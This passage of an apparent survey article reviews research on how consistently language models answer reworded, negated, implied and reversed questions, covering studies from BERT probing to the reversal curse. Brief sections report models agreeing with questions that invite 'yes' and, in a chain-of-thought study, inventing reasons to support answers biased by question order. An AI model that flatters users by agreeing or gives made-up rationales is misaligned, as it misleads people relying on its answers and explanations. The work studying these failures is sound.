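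However, a model that doesn't know an answer can often narrow it down to a few plausible ones, as BERT did with Rome and Florence for the composer Conti. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each wording. Over five independent wordings, its chance of being right at least once is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each wording, and its guesses are independent, it has a 61% chance of being right at least once over nine wordings. In practice a model often repeats the same guess, which brings the figure down towards 10%. But even a much lower chance per wording could account for GPT-4.1's result. If the SimpleQA questions had about eight paraphrases each, as the GSM8K questions did, an independent chance of 2.8% per wording would produce the full 20.4%.

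For 7.2% of the questions GPT-4.1 missed at first, or about a third of the 20.4%, the most common grade across rewordings was "correct". Scattered lucky guesses are a poor explanation for these, and the original wording was probably the obstacle. In the other two-thirds, correct answers were not the most common result, and luck could account for many of them.

A separate way to check whether a model knows an answer would help. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) examined six such methods. Some involve asking the model how confident it is or whether it needs more information. Others use the probability of its answer or a trained probe on its activations. The researchers tested the methods on multiple-choice questions, using instruction-trained models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They then added spaces or typos, shuffled the answer options, or put a worked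 example before the question, none of which should affect what a model knows.

The verdicts changed anyway. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the questions that a method classed as known overlapped before and after each change, did the same for the unknown questions, and combined the two overlaps into one score. Asking Llama-3.1-8B about its confidence scored 31% when they shuffled the options. Asking Mistral-7B whether it needed more information scored 4% when they added a worked example, probably because the model copied the "No" in the example.

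This score penalizes methods that class few questions as unknown. One method offers "none of the above" as an extra option and treats choosing it as a sign of ignorance. When extra spaces were added to the prompt, it gave the same verdict on 93% of questions for Mistral but scored 40%. The disagreement between methods is more worrying. On a common-sense benchmark, this method and the one that asks for confidence agreed on whether Mistral knew the answer for 7% of the questions. A researcher who used either method to decide which of GPT-4.1's correct answers were lucky guesses would need a reason to trust it over the other.

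### Paraphrasing before answering

A model that can answer a question in some wordings but not others might do better by considering several wordings at once. Faghih and colleagues tested this with seven models on part of SimpleQA. Each model wrote several paraphrases of the question, then used them all to give one answer. Six models got more questions right, which the researchers take as evidence that the technique recovers latent knowledge.

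Most of the models also attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from about 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its unanswered questions fell by 2.6 points, with almost no change in wrong answers. GPT-4o instead attempted fewer questions and got fewer right, but a larger share of its attempts were correct. It is unclear how much the paraphrases themselves contributed without a comparison in which the researchers simply encouraged the models to answer more often.

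Taking the most common grade across wordings didn't help on SimpleQA either. Of the 13 models, only GPT-4.1 improved, by 0.1 points. Other ways of combining paraphrases may work better. *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering* describes a 2025 study by Lauriola and colleagues in which evaluating several paraphrases together improved accuracy.

### Yes/no questions

Some changes of wording push a model towards a particular answer. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) varied yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms, or by adding milder or stronger phrases that invite agreement, such as "isn't it?". They tested both open and commercial models, many of which said yes more often when the question invited agreement.

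The models had particular trouble with antonyms. If someone changes "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?" to "Is the Nile shorter than the Thames?", a consistent model has to switch from yes to no. A model that just tends to say yes will contradict itself here, but a test that uses only synonyms can't detect this because yes is a consistent answer to both versions of the question.

Takayama and colleagues also found that some of these tendencies already exist in pretrained models and that later training doesn't fully remove them. On this evidence, training on human preferences isn't the only source of the problem, though it may add to it by teaching models to be agreeable. Most recent tests could suggest that this training is the cause because they cover only instruction-trained models.

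Opinion questions have no correct answer, so they test only consistency. *Measuring LLMs Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* reports tests of five models on 200 such questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable.

### Size, reasoning and release date

Larger models are usually more consistent. In the Qwen 3 family, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 4.1% for the one with 32 billion. On SimpleQA the rate rose from 9.1% to 15.0%, but only because the smallest model declined to answer 90% of the original questions and got none of them right.

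Faghih and colleagues also ran the Qwen 3 models in a mode that produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer. This lowered the mismatch rate of all six models on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, but raised it for four of the six on SimpleQA. A likely reason is that reasoning helps a model work out an answer but can't supply a fact the model never learned. The Qwen models got at most 5% of the SimpleQA questions right, so the SimpleQA result may not hold for models that can answer more of them.

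In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) give the clearest comparison of models by release date. They added a related but uninformative sentence before each question, without changing the question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they said that artists might release an EP in any year of their career. They drew 30 answers with and without such sentences and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted.

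Comparisons between wordings have to allow for random sampling, which can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) repeated identical multiple-choice questions in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* and found that small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of them consistently. Medium-sized models were much more consistent.

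Wu and colleagues tested 26 models and found that newer ones tended to change their answers less often. This trend comes from a single benchmark of high-school statistics questions, where steadiness was a poor guide to correctness. For 16 of the models, the researchers measured how well steadiness separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.60 on the statistics questions, compared with 0.82 on SimpleQA and 0.92 on a set of arithmetic word problems. The newer models' steadier answers are therefore weak evidence that they understood the material better.

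The paraphrase results for individual models are also getting old. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 came out in 2025, and Faghih and colleagues used GPT-5 only to judge paraphrases. Models released in 2026 are considerably more capable, and the trend with model size suggests they also answer more consistently. GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA and GSM8K suggest any remaining inconsistency will be easiest to find on obscure facts, where even a strong model often doesn't know the answer.

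## Negated and implied questions

A model can give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question and still lack implication consistency, the compatibility of its answers to related questions. If it accepts that a viper is a vertebrate, for example, it should also accept that a viper has a brain. To measure implication consistency, a researcher needs pairs of questions in which a certain answer to question 1 requires a certain answer to question 2:

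implication consistency = pairs where the model gives both answers ÷ pairs where it gives that answer to question 1

Which pairs count depends on the model's answers to question 1, so scores for different models, or for different kinds of implication, may be based on quite different questions.

### Adding "not"

Negation provides the simplest constraint. "Birds can fly" and "Birds cannot fly" can't both be true, so a model that completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly" has contradicted itself, whether or not it has learned the fact. Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's sentences by hand, producing 42,867 negated sentences. They gave both versions to five pretrained models and recorded how often the top-ranked word stayed the same.

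The table shows how often this happened, in percent, for BERT-large and two other early models, Transformer-XL and ELMo.

| Type of fact | BERT-large | Transformer-XL | ELMo 5.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 20.1 | 47.1 | 22.9 |
| T-REx, one subject to one object | 22.7 | 88.7 | 56.5 |
| T-REx, many subjects to one object | 45.0 | 46.6 | 89.4 |
| T-REx, many to many | 54.2 | 44.2 | 80.5 |
| Common sense | 31.3 | 32.0 | 53.5 |
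| Reworded quiz questions | 41.9 | 46.9 | 53.1 |

Adding "not" to a prompt sometimes raised the probability that BERT-large gave to the same completion. It gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and 74% after "Birds cannot". It gave "Plato" 22% after "Platonism is named after" and 79% after "Platonism is not named after". In other cases its answer changed, as when it completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with Toyota and "Lexus is not owned by ___" with Ferrari.

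A model can change its top word without understanding the negation. BERT-large gave the same answer with and without "not" for only 0.3% of birth dates, but Kassner and Schütze point out that its answers to the negated versions were often nonsense. They also compared the models' full rankings of candidate words, which were usually very similar with and without "not". As a check, they compared BERT-large's rankings for two people, such as Einstein and Newton, in the same positive sentence. For most types of fact, changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

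"Birds cannot ___" is arguably a poor question, because almost any verb makes it true. A pretrained model also predicts likely text rather than true text, and it may answer "fly" because people write that penguins are birds that cannot fly. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are rare in the training text, so a model relies on the most similar sentence it has seen, which is usually positive. This would explain the errors, but it would also mean that LAMA's positive sentences may test word association as much as knowledge.

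A second experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers left the sentence unchanged but put a single word and a question mark in front of it, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT-large then answered "talk". They used only questions that BERT-large had previously answered correctly, and varied how misleading the added word was. Before "Munich is located in ___", for example, they put one of these:

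- "Dinosaurs?", a randomly chosen word, which lowered accuracy by 22 points on the largest group of T-REx facts;
- "Somalia?", a correct answer for some other subject, which lowered it by 48 points;
- "Prussia?", a wrong answer that BERT-large itself had ranked highly, which lowered it by 60 points.

After misleading words like "Prussia", BERT answered only 0.5% of the birthplace questions correctly. Putting 20 neutral sentences between the misleading word and the question hardly helped on birthplaces, although it reduced the loss on the T-REx facts to 41 points. The researchers chose these words to exploit BERT's near misses, so the results are close to the worst case. But a one-word question implies nothing about where Munich is, and a model that had firmly stored the fact should have been able to ignore the question.

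### Training on negated statements

If negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text, training on more of them might help. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training BERT-base from scratch on sentences about an invented world with 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as good and bad. The subjects belonged to ten groups whose members shared properties. Positive and negative sentences were equally common in the training text.

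For 70% of the subjects, the training data included both kinds of sentence, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For the rest, it included only one kind, and the researchers kept the other for the test. The model could in principle infer the missing sentences from the training sentences about the subject and the rest of its group. It filled in 90% of the blanks correctly in sentences from the training data but only 20% in the held-out sentences, where it did equally badly on positive and negative ones.

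The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to label complete sentences as true or false. It labelled every test sentence correctly, including ones that differed from a training sentence only by a "not". So the network could learn negation, but filling in missing words had not taught it to generalise. The comparison isn't quite fair, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among 20 adjectives. Still, Laubrock's finding that some pretrained models answered negated statements poorly until they received instruction training supports the same conclusion.

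### Negation in recent models

Instruction training has not solved the problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested open and commercial models by negating questions from existing benchmarks that each model had answered correctly, then checking whether the meaning of its answer changed. It changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model, so even the best model gave the same answer more than a third of the time.

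When the models did change their answer, the new one was of the right type 87.2% to 97.8% of the time. This suggests that they can produce a suitable alternative but often don't. Models also tended to favour a particular answer when a question was negated, and they changed their original answer less often when it was the favoured one.

Yes/no questions avoid the problem of open-ended blanks, but negation can make a "yes" ambiguous. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that Pauw was born in Amsterdam?" may well expect the answer yes, meaning that he was. A model that answers yes to both this question and the positive version hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore includes more neutral wordings, such as "Is it false that…", and compares "not correct" with "incorrect" to separate the effect of the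 word "not" from the effect of the meaning.

Several negations in one sentence are harder still. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 350 families of logic problems, each family stating one problem in different forms. Without worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent on 50% of the families with nested negation. It scored 84% on conditional fallacies (such as inferring A from "if A then B" and B), 92% on problems with words like "all" and "some", and 100% on problems that chain several steps together. The scores show that the difficulty is quite specific to negation, though they may not carry over to ordinary questions because the problems come from templates.

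### What kind of thing something is

Models can also be inconsistent about class membership when the prompt contains no negation. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, asked BERT the same question in the singular and the plural. It completed "A car is a ___" with "vehicle" and "Cars are ___" with "trees". Both times it had to choose from nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable.

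An earlier test had used only 18 words, and BERT chose the right category for all of them in the singular. Ravichander and colleagues extended the list to 576 words, with these results:

| BERT's answer | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Right in the singular | 67.5% |
| Right in the plural | 44.1% |
| Right in both | 36.6% |
| Right in neither | 25.0% |

BERT got the plural question right for 54% of the words it had got right in the singular, and for 23% of the others. A right answer in the singular only weakly predicted a right answer in the plural. Asking only the singular question would have overstated BERT's knowledge, because it got nearly twice as many words right in the singular as in both forms.

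The baselines make these results look worse. When the researchers gave BERT only the plural noun followed by a blank, it chose the right category 39.8% of the time, so adding the word "are" gained only about four points. Word2vec, an older method that assigns each word a single fixed list of numbers, did better than BERT on the combined test. Picking the category whose numbers were closest to the word's gave the right answer in both singular and plural for 43.8% of the words.

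"Cars are ___" usually continues with an adjective such as "expensive", but the program allows only nine nouns. BERT assigns low probabilities to these nouns, and their ranking may be close to arbitrary, so the plural result may underestimate what BERT had learned about cars. Sentence form also helps to explain why BERT did well in the singular, where the question resembles a dictionary definition. When Wikipedia contained the exact pattern, as in "a robin is a bird", BERT was right 78.3% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that BERT may mostly be retrieving phrases from its training text.

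They found a similar limit when they trained a classifier on BERT's activations to recognise category pairs such as "skyscraper" and "building". The classifier was 92.8% accurate on category words it had seen in training, but 58.5% accurate on new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

BERT showed more knowledge of categories when prompted with other wordings. In *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, Hanna and Mareček report accuracy of up to 57% when they asked BERT directly for the category of a word. BERT's score for a single sentence is therefore weak evidence of how much it knows about categories in general.

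Class membership also has implications. If a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a robin is an animal. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, describe a 2022 study by Lin and Ng, who tested this with a classifier on BERT's activations. When the classifier had recognised both steps, it also recognised the conclusion about 80% of the time. However, Cao and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained on both direct and indirect pairs, so it may have learned the pattern from these examples rather than from BERT.

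### What follows from a fact

One fact usually follows from another only with the help of a third. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested such cases before turning to their main subject, editing a model's answers. They argued that having beliefs is a matter of degree and that some logical consistency is one sign of having them.

Their models had about 100 million parameters, roughly the size of BERT-base. Before testing, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to label statements as true or false, and BART-base, a model that generates text, to answer questions. Elazar and colleagues, by contrast, tested pretrained models without fine-tuning them. The results therefore apply to small models fine-tuned for each task.

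Paraphrase consistency was 69.5% on zsRE, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 25.8% on Wikidata5m, a set of facts from a knowledge base. One zsRE pair consists of the questions of which team Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with. In one Wikidata5m pair, the model has to complete "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to" and "Mary Lowe Good has relation 'winner of' to". Both the name and the relation change, and the sentences are ungrammatical. She also won several awards, so two different answers could both be correct. At least some of the 74.2% disagreement is therefore not contradiction.

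As with BERT on ParaRel, the models were more consistent when they answered the main question correctly. On zsRE, the answers agreed in 91.8% of pairs when the main answer was right and in 61.4% when it was wrong.

For implication, Hase and colleagues used Leap-of-Thought, which Talmor and colleagues had published in 2020 to train models to reason with unstated knowledge. It contains pairs such as:

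- A: A viper is a vertebrate.
- B: A viper has a brain.

Given that vertebrates have brains, "a viper is a vertebrate" implies "a viper has a brain." The contrapositive is that if a viper has no brain, it isn't a vertebrate. When the fine-tuned models correctly accepted statements like the first, they also answered correctly on the implied statement 85.6% of the time. When they got the implied statement wrong, they rejected the first only 16.5% of the time, even though the contrapositive required it.

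It would be easy to conclude that the models could reason forwards but not backwards. However, the two scores count the same contradictions as shares of different totals. A model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate but denies that it has a brain violates both rules. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of what happened for every 1,000 statements like A that the models accepted:

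| | Right answer on B | Wrong answer on B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A | 856 | 144 |
| Rejects A | about 40 | about 28 |

The 85.6% comes from the top row, where 856 of 1,000 answers were right. The 16.5% comes from the right-hand column, where the models rejected A in about 28 of 172 cases. The same 144 pairs account for the errors in both scores. They are a small part of the row but most of the column, because the models rarely rejected A.

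(The bottom-left figure relies on another result in the paper. In a set of pairs where the models had wrongly rejected A, they got B right 58.3% of the time.)

The reconstruction also suggests that the models' answers were not independent. If they had been, the contrapositive score would have equalled the share of A statements that the models rejected, about 6%. The actual score was higher, and the models got B right 86% of the time after accepting A, compared with 58% after rejecting it. This is some evidence of a connection between the two answers, though it could also arise because models know more about some animals than others.

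### The linking rule

Even the 144 pairs may not be contradictions. "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has no brain" conflict only if vertebrates have brains. A model that rejects this rule is wrong about vertebrates, but it hasn't contradicted itself. Hase and colleagues did not ask their models about the rule, so the contradiction rate among the pairs where the models accepted A is at most 14.4%.

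Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) filled this gap in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They also used Leap-of-Thought but asked each model about three statements per item, such as "A bird has a wing", "A blackbird is a bird" and "A blackbird has a wing". They scored a model only on items where it accepted the linking statement, which here is the one about class membership ("A blackbird is a bird"). They discarded 593 of the 1,289 items as flawed, including one that labelled "A flower is a plant" as never true.

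They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | Accepts the conclusion after accepting both premises | Rejects the general statement after rejecting the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.5 | 75.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| Claude 2.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 84.2 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 85.8 |
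| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6 | 84.0 | 87.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.7 | 85.7 | 89.6 |

GPT-4 accepted both premises and then denied the conclusion about 15% of the time. This is better evidence of contradiction than the results for vipers, because GPT-4 had accepted the linking statement, but it is not conclusive. General statements in English allow exceptions, so someone can accept that a bird can fly and that a penguin is a bird, but deny that a penguin can fly.

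Most of the difference between the contrapositive scores of 79% to 90% and RoBERTa's 16.5% may come from the data. Many of the general statements that Ward and colleagues used are false, such as "A bird is a woody plant". A model that answers accurately will reject both the general statement and the conclusion, which counts as a success on the contrapositive. RoBERTa had few chances to succeed this way because the statements it received as A seem to have been true. Only two of the 14 models scored above RoBERTa's 85.6% for accepting the conclusion, but RoBERTa had special training on this kind of data and did not have to accept the linking rule.

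Size and instruction training had no clear effect. Claude Instant 1.2, a small and relatively old model, did better than Claude 3 Opus on accuracy and on accepting the conclusion. The pretrained and instruction-trained versions of Mistral's larger models differed by only a couple of points. The two versions of Mistral 7B had identical scores on every measure, which is surprising given their different training and may be a recording error.

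### The same comparison in both directions

Some constraints need almost no outside knowledge. If Buffalo is larger than Lota, then Lota is not larger than Buffalo. This follows from the meaning of "larger", so rejecting a linking rule could hardly make a model's conflicting answers consistent.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used 4,834 pairs of such questions about places, people, books, films and songs. The questions in each pair differ only in the order of the names, so the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other. The researchers left out famous subjects to make the questions harder, and required a minimum difference between the two values so that "no" could not be correct for both questions. They asked every model to reason step by step before answering, and drew ten answers to each question.

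One pair asks whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. In a larger sample of 200 answers to each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the question about the river 198 times, usually because India is in the northern hemisphere. It incorrectly answered no to the question about the salt flat 126 times. In one of these answers, it reasoned that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other, though it had usually compared their hemispheres when the river came first.

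The researchers did not count every contradiction. A pair counted only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which requires it to give the same answer in at least 15 of the 20 responses. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of comparison in general, and the error had to go in the same direction. Occasional slips therefore don't count. These are the rates for all the models:

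| Model | Pairs that met the criteria (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained) | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
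| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking, 64,000 tokens | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking, 1,024 tokens | 0.04 |

Newer models didn't always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four times the rate of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, although their accuracy was broadly similar. The pretrained Llama had a higher rate than its instruction-trained counterpart, so training models to please users can't be the whole cause. This agrees with Takayama and colleagues' findings on the tendency to say yes.

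Ambiguous questions could account for some of the lower rates. A program removed pairs it classified as ambiguous, but one of the researchers checked a sample of the rest and found that about 2% were still ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen rates are below 2%. But the best models evidently answered most ambiguous pairs consistently, and ambiguity can't explain a rate of 13.49%. GPT-4o mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers changed the temperature.

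Arcuschin and colleagues argue that models often lean towards yes or no because of the form of the question and then produce reasons to support that answer. They acknowledge that changing the order of the names may instead change which facts a model recalls. In some pairs, for instance, a model gave different release dates for the same film. The researchers used another language model to classify the contradictions. For a typical model, about half the contradictory pairs had different facts but the same argument, which fits either explanation. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which recall can't explain. These shares are approximate because the classifier was only moderately reliable on such fine distinctions.

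### How far written-out reasoning helps

The clearest comparison is between versions of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84% to 0.04%, or two pairs out of 4,834, when it had a short thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, had a rate of 0.37%, against 1.23% for DeepSeek V3. However, all the models wrote out some reasoning, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. GPT-4o also matched R1's rate without special training in long reasoning.

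Claude improved partly because it sometimes didn't answer. With the 1,024-token budget, it failed to give a clear yes or no in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens this fell to 6.5%, but the rate of contradictory pairs rose to 0.25%. About 80% of the contradictory pairs at the larger budget included a question that the model had sometimes left unanswered at the smaller one. Arcuschin and colleagues read these responses and found that the longer reasoning sometimes led the model to make up reasons for an answer.

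*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* also found that reasoning had mixed effects. Reasoning raised the consistency of GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4% but did not improve that of the larger GPT-5.4 overall. When GPT-5.4 reasoned explicitly, it did better on nested negation and conditional fallacies but much worse on problems with words like "all" and "some", where it had scored 92% without explicit reasoning. The researchers don't know whether this loss comes from how the model learned to reason or from its reliance on a problem's surface form.

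## Facts asked in reverse order or in combination

A language model can know a fact and still fail to produce it when the question is reversed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Both questions are about the same fact, so no rule is needed to link them, unlike in the example of vipers and brains. The researchers used the term "reversal curse" for the narrower claim that a next-word model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn to answer "Who is B?" with A.

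A model that answers "I don't know" to the reversed question has failed to make an inference, while one that names someone else has contradicted its first answer, provided that only one person fits the description. The two failures are easy to confuse because a model that has to output a name will do so even if no name is much more probable than the others.

### Invented celebrities

To control what the models had seen, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short sentences about them. The sentences always put the name first for 30 of the people and the description first for another 30. For a further 30, the training data contained both orders in separate sentences, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order, and the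 test questions used new wordings.

The largest model gave these results:

| Order in training | Right when the question keeps that order | Right when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3%.

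A model could score zero even if the right name had become slightly more likely without becoming its top choice. The researchers therefore gave the models each description in ten new wordings and compared the log probability of the right name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference. In eleven of them, the right name's average log probability was slightly lower than the random name's, so the tests were probably not just too small to detect a benefit.

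The model has failed to make an inference. Asked who composed the piece, it may well give a wrong name, which technically contradicts what it says about Hawthorne. But its probabilities show no sign of the fact when the question is asked in this direction, so the wrong name is weak evidence that the model has stored a conflicting claim about the composer.

The result held for Llama-7B and for a larger training set of 40,000 documents. It also held when Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions for answering certain questions and then asked those questions. The models were right more than 80% of the time when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time when it gave the answer first, an accuracy the researchers attributed to chance.

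### Celebrities and their parents

For real people, the researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time (28% according to a note elsewhere in the paper). The scoring was generous, since one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

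The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. So GPT-4 failed to reverse about two-thirds of the facts it had just stated.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, so its answers about celebrities and their parents don't directly test the claim about training. Berglund and colleagues suspect that texts usually mention the celebrity before the parent. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. However, the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

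The experiment shows missing inferences, but not how many of the failures were contradictions. The prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know", and the score doesn't distinguish that from a wrong name. A different name could even be correct, because the parent may have other children.

### Why training works in one direction

For a next-word model, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) on the sentence "A is B" is as follows, leaving out the word "is":

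loss = −log p(A) − log p(B | A)

Reducing the first term makes A more likely at the start of a text, and reducing the second makes B more likely after A. The loss has no term for p(A | B), the probability of A after B, because the model never had to predict A when B came earlier in the text.

An update could still help with the reverse question indirectly if the same weights served both directions. A toy model shows why they may not. All its knowledge is in a table of numbers, with a row for each name or description it has just read and a column for each one that might follow. Training on "A is B" raises the number in row A, column B. The answer to "B is ___" depends on the number in row B, column A, which the update does not change.

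*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2024) that, as a simplified one-layer model is trained, the probability of B after A approaches one, while the probability of A after B never rises above that of a random guess. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) contains a similar proof that, when another simplified model is trained in one direction only, the right answer to the reverse question scores no higher than any other candidate. GPT-3's log probabilities for the invented celebrities follow much the same pattern.

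Researchers have only a tentative explanation for full-sized networks. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" changes the network's representation of A so that it carries information about B. The update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A at that moment, so it may not change the representation of B, even though that would also make sense. They also cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training texts influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Texts that mentioned the two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts that mentioned them in the reverse order.

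These failures don't make the model inconsistent as a predictor of text, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and probability theory doesn't require a model that assigns a high probability to one to do the same for the other. Berglund and colleagues criticize the model for learning poorly. Writers often vary the order, so seeing a fact in one order is evidence that it will appear in the other, and a good learner would use that evidence.

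### The same fact in the prompt

GPT-3 can reliably reverse a statement if it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put the sentences about invented people into the prompt, along with three worked examples, then gave one half of a sentence and asked for the other. The three larger sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 96.7% in the other.

When the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, the input contains both the name and the description. The network's attention mechanism lets each position draw on earlier ones, so the model can find the description and copy the name next to it. The weights don't have to connect the two. After training, the sentence is no longer available, and the model has to retrieve the name from the description using its weights alone. The reversal curse therefore concerns what a model can retrieve from its weights, and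 it doesn't show that the model fails to understand that "A is B" implies "B is A".

### Training in both directions

The obvious remedy is to train the model to predict A from B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this by adding a reversed copy of every training text. Reversing the text word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which doesn't help a model produce the name in its normal order. They therefore tried reversing the text while keeping names intact, and also cutting it at random into segments of up to 25 tokens and reversing their order.

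They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities like those of Berglund and colleagues. These are its scores on reversed questions, in percent:

| Fine-tuning text | Name first in the original | Description first in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Plus reversed copies with names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Plus reversed copies in random segments | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Accuracy in the original direction hardly suffered. Descriptions were harder to recover than names, probably because they are longer and vary more.

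The gains were much smaller in pretraining. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in both directions named the celebrity when given the parent 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal direction. With ten attempts, the figures were 10.4% and 3.9%. Both models were small and did badly on these questions in either direction.

Models trained on reversed text also depend on the order of facts in that text. In a test with invented biographies, models trained on suitably reversed text gave the person's full name about 99% of the time when given all six biographical details, but almost never when given only the birth date. The name comes after all the details in the reversed biographies, so the models had learned to produce it from the whole set.

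Another remedy is to hide words in the middle of a text, as BERT's training does. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared BERT-large with Gemma 3 4B, Google's next-word model. They trained the models on some facts in both orders, to teach them that the relation was reversible, and tested them on facts the models had seen in only one order. With ordinary next-word training, Gemma's accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero. When each training sentence followed a copy of itself with blanks, Gemma reached 45.0% on invented celebrities, compared with BERT's 86.4%.

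The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding A, and accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. The models could answer "Who is B?" only if training had required them to predict A. Predicting A wasn't always enough, since on one dataset BERT-style training succeeded reliably only when it sometimes hid both A and B. Golovneva and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which models like BERT still showed the reversal curse.

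### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might use a single representation of the fact for both, or a separate one for each. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a single representation in the activations just before the model supplied the missing name or description. If the two directions shared a representation, the activations for "A is ___" and "B is ___" should be more similar than those for unrelated facts. The activations for the two directions were far apart in both BERT and Gemma.

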